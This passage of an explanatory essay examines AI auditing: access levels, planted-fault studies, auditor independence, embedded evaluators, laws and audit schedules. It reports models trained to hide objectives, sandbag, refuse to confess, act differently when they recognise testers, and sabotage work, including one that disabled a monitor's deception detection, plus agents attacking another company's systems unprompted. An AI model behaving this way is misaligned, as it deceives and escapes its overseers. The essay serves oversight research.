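White-box access makes three kinds of work possible. First, the auditor can search for failures far more efficiently. They calculate how a tiny change to each part of an input would affect the output, then repeatedly change the input in the direction that worsens the output most. This works especially well on images. It is harder with text because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, though researchers have found ways around that.

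Auditors can also retrain a copy of the model to see what it might do if someone else modified it. Retraining on a small number of harmful examples has undone almost all the safety training of some large language models. An auditor who could only chat with such a model before it was retrained might conclude that it couldn't help a criminal, when it had only been trained to refuse.

Finally, a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. Black-box tests can find examples of this, but finding none proves little. If a classifier trained on the model's activations can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably isn't using that information, though a better classifier might still distinguish them.

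Cen and Alur defend black-box testing as the minimum that every auditor should have, because the auditor observes the system's own behaviour, the same test works on different models, and the developer keeps its secrets. They accept that such tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it follows good practice, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less than it seems. An auditor can find out whether the bank's program approves fewer women just by running it, but needs more access to find out why, or what a model would do in circumstances that nobody has tried.

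Documents and internals are also of limited use without people to explain them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). Staff can point to the few documents that matter and describe what happens when a deadline conflicts with a written policy.

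Companies worry that giving auditors deep access will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box tests on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room on its premises. Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already handle secrets under comparable restrictions.

### Searching for planted faults

An audit report can't show how many faults the auditor missed. To measure this, researchers plant a fault in a model and see whether auditors who haven't been told what the fault is can find it.

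Marks and colleagues ran an exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue high scores in ways its training was not meant to reward, and then to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. The paper also describes an exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

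People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) repeated the Marks exercise with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess and stopped considering others. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools, which read the model's internals, and a search engine for its training data were key to success, and both need more than black-box access. The researchers had used this exercise to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

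Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more faults and got a less favourable result for interpretability. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

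| Tools available to the AI auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus altering the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus writing the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools are black-box tools, although public chatbots usually don't offer them. They worked well only when a second AI model supplied a varied set of prompts, and otherwise did no better than ordinary chat.

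How well interpretability worked depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on example conversations. With the milder form of training against confessions, white-box tools raised the average success rate on the document-trained models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but hardly changed it on the conversation-trained ones. With the stronger form, the tools made the auditor slightly less successful on both. The difference between planting methods may partly explain the better results in Anthropic's replay, because Marks and colleagues had also used documents to plant their objective.

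Tools didn't always help, even when they exposed a clue. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The interpretability tool pointed to features for competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and never guessed the behaviour. In other cases, the tool produced so many false leads that the auditor stopped following better ones. A stronger auditor, human or AI, might make better use of the same clues, so these figures aren't a reason to withhold white-box access. They do suggest that an impressive list of tools in an audit report may be weak evidence of what the auditor could have found.

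Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They prepared five models and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur stopped the crashes by disabling the monitor's ability to detect deception. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model, and a human researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

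The researcher judged all five models correctly. The AI auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although it had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts correctly. Averaging hid the evidence, because if ten transcripts in 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 0, the average is less than 0.05. The researcher found the saboteurs by reading the worst transcripts instead. The test was fairly easy, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and it involved only one experienced human auditor and five models.

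### When a model responds to the tester

All these methods depend on a model behaving under examination much as it does in ordinary use. A scoring program does, because it has no information about who is running it, but a language model may have such information. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives the model the email address of a user logged in to an Anthropic account.

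In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of whether this affects models' behaviour. They gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities, divided equally among well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public. None of the tasks related to the user.

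With the well-known AI people, Claude's behaviour differed slightly from its behaviour with the general public:

- Its stated confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 1.4 percentage points.
- Its estimated chance of solving hard problems fell by 1.5 points.
- The grades it gave to other answers fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale.
- In the task about predicting its own actions, it reasoned before answering 4 points more often.

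Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own actions fell by 5 points. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers then tried her identity on 24 models from six families, and 22 of them reported lower confidence than with ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant for 16.

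Reading the models' reasoning would seldom have revealed this. In the main experiment, a search of 14,066 responses found that Claude mentioned recognising the user in 0.84 per cent and being tested in 1.5 per cent. Older models often mentioned such things. Most of the newest hardly ever do, but their behaviour still shifts.

The average effects are too small to overturn most audit findings, and Zhong and colleagues mainly measured what models say about themselves, not how they perform important tasks. They also chose tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot study. More clear-cut tasks, such as judging whether a transcript contained cheating, had shown none. Still, an auditor can't assume that being personally obscure will prevent these effects. In a repeat of the experiment with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the second-largest shift came from an invented person with an email address at Redwood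 Research, an AI safety organisation.

An auditor can partly address the problem by running the same tests under several ordinary identities and reporting any differences. That wouldn't help if the model recognised the test itself. The 3,000 clean results would then support a conclusion only about how the model behaves in tests, and the auditor couldn't use them to conclude that it gives real users dangerous advice in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

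According to Krywko, Chiodo responds that auditors must also find ways to sample a model when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study, is unconvinced by checking random real conversations because it doesn't let auditors anticipate problems.

Steinhardt's objection is strongest for rare dangers. If a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations, an auditor who reads 10,000 of them has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it, whereas a test can create the dangerous situation on purpose. But the auditor can use real conversations to check whether the tests are realistic. Suppose a model gives overconfident medical advice in 1 per cent of test conversations and 5 per cent of similar real ones. The auditor would have good reason to distrust the other test results. A close match would be reassuring about common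 faults, but the model might still behave differently in tests and in real use when it had a chance to commit sabotage. Before a model's release, the auditor could sample only the company's internal use.

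## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor with enough access to find a fault may still have reasons not to report it. Suppose the bank hired the firm that found women getting car loans 77 per cent as often as men, and the firm hopes to be hired again next year. The bank could instead have hired a less careful firm, which would have accepted the bank's correction about withdrawn applications without checking the men's files.

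An auditor is independent if the auditee can't make the auditor's income, access or freedom to speak depend on a favourable conclusion. Independence has four parts:

- Selection: who picks the auditor, and who can dismiss them?
- Payment: whose money is it, and does the amount depend on the result?
- Publication: who decides what outsiders may read?
- Discipline: who checks the auditor's work, and who can punish bad work?

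An auditor can be independent in some respects and not in others. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment for its current work at OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff it sends and can ask for redactions.

### The conflict when the auditee pays

Suppose the auditing firm makes $200,000 a year from the bank, and a critical report would raise its chance of losing next year's contract by 50 percentage points. Writing that report would cost the firm $100,000 on average. If a false report has a 2 per cent chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the firm $1 million in fines and lost business, the average cost of writing it is $20,000.

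The audit firm's incentive would reverse if somebody other than the bank picked next year's auditor, because a critical report would then cost the firm nothing. It would also reverse if inspectors rechecked enough reports to raise the chance of discovery to 20 per cent, because a false report would then cost the firm $200,000 on average.

The conflict of interest can affect an audit's result even if nobody lies. Honest auditors differ in how strict they are, so if four firms out of five would fail the bank's program, the bank can look for the fifth. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around like this. It also recommends compulsory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for anyone moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

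Auditors also have reputations to protect. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it had signed off on the energy company Enron's books. However, the risk of collapse did not stop Andersen from signing off on them.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from pollution audits. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Many polluting plants there had to have private firms regularly audit their emissions and report the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

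The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four features:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool instead of payment from the plant.
3. Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
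4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. In fact 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad firms with good ones.

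The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This effect is small by the usual convention, but very few studies of audits have measured pollution itself. The heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the cuts.

The researchers changed selection, payment and checking together, so they couldn't determine how much each contributed. A government that copied only the common pool might get a much smaller improvement.

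### What carries over to AI

An AI company that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a chemical plant that hires its own, so random assignment and pooled payment should help with AI too. Back-checks are harder to copy, because they only work when two people measuring the same thing would get the same answer. The car loan audit meets this condition, because a second auditor could take the same 2,000 files, recalculate the approval rates and get 77 per cent again.

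Many AI risks have no agreed measure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger that AI models might speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. There is no more accurate test that could settle the question. If METR's pay had depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, it would have had a reason to guess what that evaluator would say.

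Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of the AI model host Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that evaluators' results are hard to compare because their methods are inconsistent. She added that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

Planted faults could partly replace back-checks. A supervisor could give every auditor ten models, three of them secretly trained to misbehave, and publish how many of the three each auditor caught. This would measure skill but not honesty, since an auditor who caught all three might still be lenient with a paying client. To check honesty, the supervisor could have a second team judge a sample of the auditor's evidence without knowing the auditor's conclusions.

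Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and a new team every year would spend much of its time learning how the company works. A lottery every three years among approved auditors might be a reasonable compromise.

### Who pays now

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models and safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

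Accenture's main AI business is helping companies and governments use the technology, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A firm that Anthropic pays on this scale seems unlikely to meet that standard, unless the money is a small part of its income.

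Evaluators that refuse payment, as Transluce has done at OpenAI, avoid the problem but need donors. A levy would be more dependable than donations. If six developers each needed a $5 million audit, a public body could collect $30 million from them in proportion to their revenue and hire the auditors itself. Each developer would then pay the same whether its auditor was strict or lenient. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators, including their funding.

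### Evaluators inside the companies

The work at Anthropic and OpenAI follows a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems, unprompted and for no purpose related to their task. In response, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models and to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. These evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them.

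Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" the same month. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire studies models' internals. The table compares Amodei's proposal with the terms for METR at Anthropic and for two of OpenAI's assessors. Its sources are Krywko, EconoTimes, Transluce and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

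| Arrangement | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposal, September | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Evaluators may publish their findings | Security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Six staff in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and internal tools | METR may publish, and Anthropic has no veto | Predefined categories; Anthropic decides what belongs in them |
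| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Six weeks; a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, and selected internal tests | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

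Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also intends to have METR look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using saved versions of the model and monitoring records. METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access.

OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may keep employees with criticisms from contacting Apollo at all.

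Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but that also means OpenAI can refuse the next request. As a modest defence, Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

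Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. It will mainly help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator has a reason to please a company that might buy it, even if it has already declined once.

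### What redaction does to a report

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

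Readers of that report know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, which is much better than an unexplained gap. But they still can't check METR's reasoning, and this matters a lot because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A company may need to redact an audit report that describes a way around a model's safeguards, because criminals could use it. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, therefore went too far when he told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, made the stronger point that redaction will be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one. Anthropic has promised not to remove a finding just for being unfavourable,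 but the most embarrassing evidence may also be commercially sensitive, and Anthropic decides whether to treat it that way.

Someone outside the company could make that decision instead, as an authority or a court does when a company claims trade secrets under the GDPR. AI evaluators have nothing equivalent. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than giving them only to managers, but the committee is part of OpenAI's governance. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests sending full reports to regulators in some cases.

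### Capture and access

Working inside a company may also make evaluators reluctant to criticise it. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and come to see them almost as friends. Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR was too close to Anthropic even before its evaluators started working inside the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors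 who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

Defenders of embedding evaluators reply that outsiders with little access find less. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it supplies the kind of work it recommends, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting Apollo.

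METR's record gives the reply some support. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. Neither example rules out capture, because outsiders cannot see the criticisms that a friendly evaluator decides not to make.

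The risk of capture depends on how long evaluators stay and who can remove them, as well as on where they work. An outside body could choose the embedded team, replace a third of its members each year, and forbid the company from ending their access without giving a reason. A second team could work off the premises, read the evidence the embedded team collects, and write its own conclusions before seeing the embedded team's. This would cost more, but it would keep the access that Apollo wants while giving people who don't socialize with the staff a say in the result.

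### Registers, licences and an auditor of auditors

Outside these private agreements, almost anyone can offer AI audits. Lawmakers in California and Virginia took steps in 2026 towards regulating who may do so, according to the Transparency Coalition, whose experts advised on some of the measures:

- California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for auditors.
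- California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.
- Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, so lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027.

Illinois has gone further on demand for audits by requiring large frontier developers to have one every year.

If auditors must be registered, the state can punish one by removing its registration. In the earlier example, a false report costs the auditing firm $1 million if anyone discovers it. If the firm would also lose its registration and all its future business, the cost might be $10 million, and lying would no longer pay even with a 2 per cent chance of discovery. But registration alone won't expose false reports, and the state can't easily strike off an auditor for bad work until it has standards that define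 bad work, so California needs both of its laws.

Depending on how California interprets "AI audit", AB 1405's ban might also apply to a journalist or academic who tests a lending program without the lender's consent. These investigators are fully independent of the company, and a register shouldn't prevent their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for good-faith researchers who follow established practice.

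In December 2026, California lawmakers proposed placing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Amodei had already listed auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The main weakness of the present arrangements is that companies can withdraw from them. A legal duty could fix this, but only if the law also settles who selects the evaluators and who approves redactions.

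None of this ensures that anyone will recheck an auditor's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect the auditors of public companies. The AI version would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Some contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which the new body would supervise but which would also gain if audits became more common.

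This body could serve the same purpose as Gujarat's back-checks. Each year it might reopen one audit in ten, rerun whatever tests it could, and have a fresh team judge the parts of the audit it couldn't rerun.

### Too few qualified people

All these schemes need people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it can't audit roles it doesn't cover. By that standard, six people from METR can examine only part of what Anthropic does. Developers also compete for the same specialists and can usually pay them more.

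The shortage weakens independence as well as quality. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, choosing among them by lottery hardly limits the developer's influence, and a regulator will hesitate to ban one of them for careless work. An evaluator who hopes for a job at the company next year has much the same conflict of interest as a firm that hopes for another contract.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that organisations form consortia or subcontract specialist work, and that accreditation have several tiers and a separate endorsement for each speciality. A security expert could then qualify without also being an expert on biological weapons. Training enough of these people will be expensive. The largest sum announced so far is the $2 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest, and Anthropic is an auditee that pays Accenture as its evaluator.

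## How often to audit

An audit describes a system as it was when the auditor examined it. If an auditor approves the bank's car loan program in January and the bank raises the pass mark in March, the approval is of little use to somebody who applies in April. Regular audits give auditors a chance to find faults that they missed or that have appeared since the last audit. Managers also have more reason to keep standards up if they know another audit is coming.

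More audits aren't always better, though. Qualified auditors are scarce, so an extra visit to one company usually means another waits longer, and a hurried audit finds less.

### Which changes each schedule catches

An auditor can come at fixed intervals, after an event such as a new release or an incident, or without warning. Between audits, a company can run monitoring software, which may show when an auditor needs to come back.

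| Change | What would probably catch it | What could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | An audit triggered by the release | A yearly audit, for up to a year |
| The bank connects the model to a new source of address data | Monitoring of the system's settings | An audit triggered only by new models |
| Many more recent immigrants start applying | Monitoring of approval rates | Any audit triggered by a change to the system, because nobody has changed it |
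| The two employees who understood the program leave | A fixed-interval audit that includes interviews | Monitoring, because the program's outputs stay the same |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends combining these schedules. Auditors would examine what changes slowly, such as governance, safety culture and security, once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor what changes from day to day, such as a model's settings and how people use it. A control that rarely changes may still deserve frequent checks if its failure would be disastrous.

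Constant monitoring can produce too many false alarms. Suppose the bank's software compares approval rates for men and women every day, and raises an alarm if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Even if the program treats everyone alike, the bank will get about 18 false alarms a year (0.05 × 365), and its staff may stop investigating them. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but the software would need more applications, and so more time, to detect a real problem.

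### How long a fault goes unnoticed

A simple model shows how much the interval matters. Suppose that faults arise at random times, that audits come every *T* months, and that each audit has the same independent chance *d* of finding a given fault. A new fault exists for *T*/2 months on average before the first audit. Finding it takes 1/*d* audits on average, so after the first audit there are 1/*d* − 1 more intervals to wait. Adding the two parts gives:

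mean time to discovery = *T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

| Schedule | Chance that each audit finds the fault | Mean time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.5 | 18 months |
| Quarterly | 0.5 | 4.5 months |
| Yearly | 0.9 | 7.3 months |
| Quarterly | 0.34 | 7.3 months |
| Yearly | 0.1 | 114 months |

Moving from yearly to quarterly audits cuts the wait before a fault is found by three quarters. Keeping the audit yearly but raising the share of faults it finds from 50 to 90 per cent cuts the wait by more than half. Four quick audits a year would match the improved yearly audit if each found about a third of the faults.

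Nobody knows the value of *d* for frontier AI, and it may be low. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its most important requirements, including third-party audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. If each audit finds only one fault in ten, yearly audits take nine and a half years on average to find a fault, and the developer will probably have retired the model by then.

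The assumption of independence also makes frequent audits look more effective than they are. Under this assumption, a fault that escaped one audit is no more likely than any other to escape the next. But an auditor who runs the same 2,000 files through an unchanged scoring program every quarter will get the same results and miss the same faults each time.

Suppose auditors always find the same half of all faults and never look for the other half. A single audit finds 50 per cent, so *d* appears to be 0.5. Four independent audits with that *d* would find 94 per cent of the faults (1 − 0.5⁴), but four of these audits would still find only 50 per cent. More frequent audits would find the first half sooner but would not find the rest.

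Anthropic's experiment with AI auditing agents suggests that blind spots of this kind are common. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate from 13 to 42 per cent, but four independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would succeed at least once 43 per cent of the time. Some of the shortfall may have come from the pooling, which required picking out the right answer from many wrong ones. Still, a regulator that can afford a second audit should probably have a different team run it with different tests.

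### Surprise visits

A company that knows when the auditor is coming can prepare. Suppose a bank's auditor always comes in January, so the staff check applicants' addresses properly only in December and January. The auditor finds nothing wrong. An auditor who arrived on a random day would have about a ten in twelve chance of coming when the staff weren't checking properly.

Random audit dates slow discovery slightly when the company isn't hiding anything. If auditors never missed a fault, they would find a new one after six months on average with fixed yearly visits, and after seven months with one visit on a random date in each calendar year. Random dates take longer because some gaps between visits exceed a year, and a fault is more likely to arise in a long gap than in a short one. Surprise is worth this delay if a company's preparation for a visit makes faults much harder to find. If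 preparation cuts the chance of finding a fault from 0.9 to 0.3, discovery takes 34 months on average with announced yearly visits and about eight months with random ones.

After a visit in January, however, the staff would know that no auditor would return until the next year, so the regulator should keep a second visit possible. Surprise visits also suit some audit work better than others. An auditor can check without warning who can copy a model's weights, but needs an appointment to interview the people who built it.

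### The intervals that rules set

Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier models when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Most of the law takes effect in 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The delay gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

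The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, would set a stricter schedule for the largest companies. The bill, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company supported parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

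ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for how organisations manage AI. Organisations certified against it have a full audit every three years and shorter surveillance visits in between, as is usual for management standards.

The table compares the three. The Illinois details come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final Act. The federal details come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced.

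| Rule | Who it covers | Regular outside audit | Between audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Every year from 2028 | The company reports on each new or substantially modified model, and normally sends the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that seeks certification | Every three years, with a surveillance visit at least once a year | The organisation audits itself |
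| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Every year | Much the same company reports as in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over three years | Also a report from a licensed assessor at least every six months | The government can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident or a substantial modification |

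The most common interval is a year, which New York City uses for its bias audits and the EU for its audits of large online platforms. But developers release models more often than that. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, and OpenAI followed GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. If a developer releases a model every three months, three of the four models it releases between yearly audits may be out of date by the next audit.

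This is less of a problem than it seems for the yearly audits in Illinois and in the federal bill, because they mainly check whether a company is following its own published safety framework. Companies have to review these frameworks only once a year, so a yearly audit is reasonable, but it is much too slow for checking how a particular model behaves. In Illinois, the developer writes the report that accompanies a new model, and has to disclose how far outsiders took part in the assessment but doesn't have to involve any.

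The triggers also depend on what counts as a substantial modification. Under the Illinois text, developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide this, so a company in a hurry has a reason to call a change minor. The federal bill would have a Commerce Department official set the criteria. Its examples include releasing a model's weights and letting customers retrain the model, when doing so makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary.

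The federal bill requires the assessor to report at least every six months and lets it choose the exact interval based on how severe the risks are and how quickly they are changing. This is better than a single interval for everyone, provided the assessor doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. If passed, the bill could also end Illinois's yearly audits before the first one takes place. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties for catastrophic risk, and names SB 315 among the laws it targets.

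### Findings that expire

However often audits happen, people will rely on old reports between them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that a finding lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true. Each certificate would list its conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and would define which changes are big enough to need a new review. After such a change, the certificate would carry a warning flag or a lower rating until an auditor had reviewed it.

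A certificate for the loan program might be based on the current model and a pass mark of 620. If the bank raised the mark to 650, applicants whose only fault was a missed payment would no longer get loans, even though the model hadn't changed. The finding that women get loans at least 80 per cent as often as men might then be false, so it should lapse. The finding that only two managers can change the pass mark would still hold. A lapse means that nobody has checked the program in its new form, not that the program has failed.

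Audit findings can go out of date quickly. If there is a 20 per cent chance each month of a change that invalidates one of an audit's assumptions, the chance that they all still hold is 51 per cent after three months (0.8³) and 7 per cent after a year (0.8¹²).

There are precedents in information security and in aviation, where an organisation that no longer meets the conditions of its approval has to apply to amend it. But AI systems may change much more often than aircraft, and some changes in behaviour are subtle or gradual. The paper acknowledges that there is no consensus on how big a change should trigger a new review. Lapsing could also discourage improvements, since a developer might put off a security fix to keep its certificate. Keeping the certificate valid for 30 days after such a fix, while an auditor reviews the change, would reduce that temptation.

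The FRONTIER Act contains a weaker version of automatic lapsing. A favourable finding would stand until an assessor decides it is no longer valid, and the assessor would then have seven days to tell the government and the company. Under automatic lapsing, the developer would lose its certificate first and have to earn it back, which would give it a reason to report changes to the auditor promptly. It would also give a dishonest developer a reason to conceal changes, so the auditor would need an independent way to detect them, such as automatic records of each new model version.

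### Evidence from workplace inspections

This arithmetic doesn't show that inspections reduce harm. The Gujarat trial couldn't show it either, because it compared two systems of auditing and not auditing with no auditing. California's workplace safety regulator chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which allows a more direct test.

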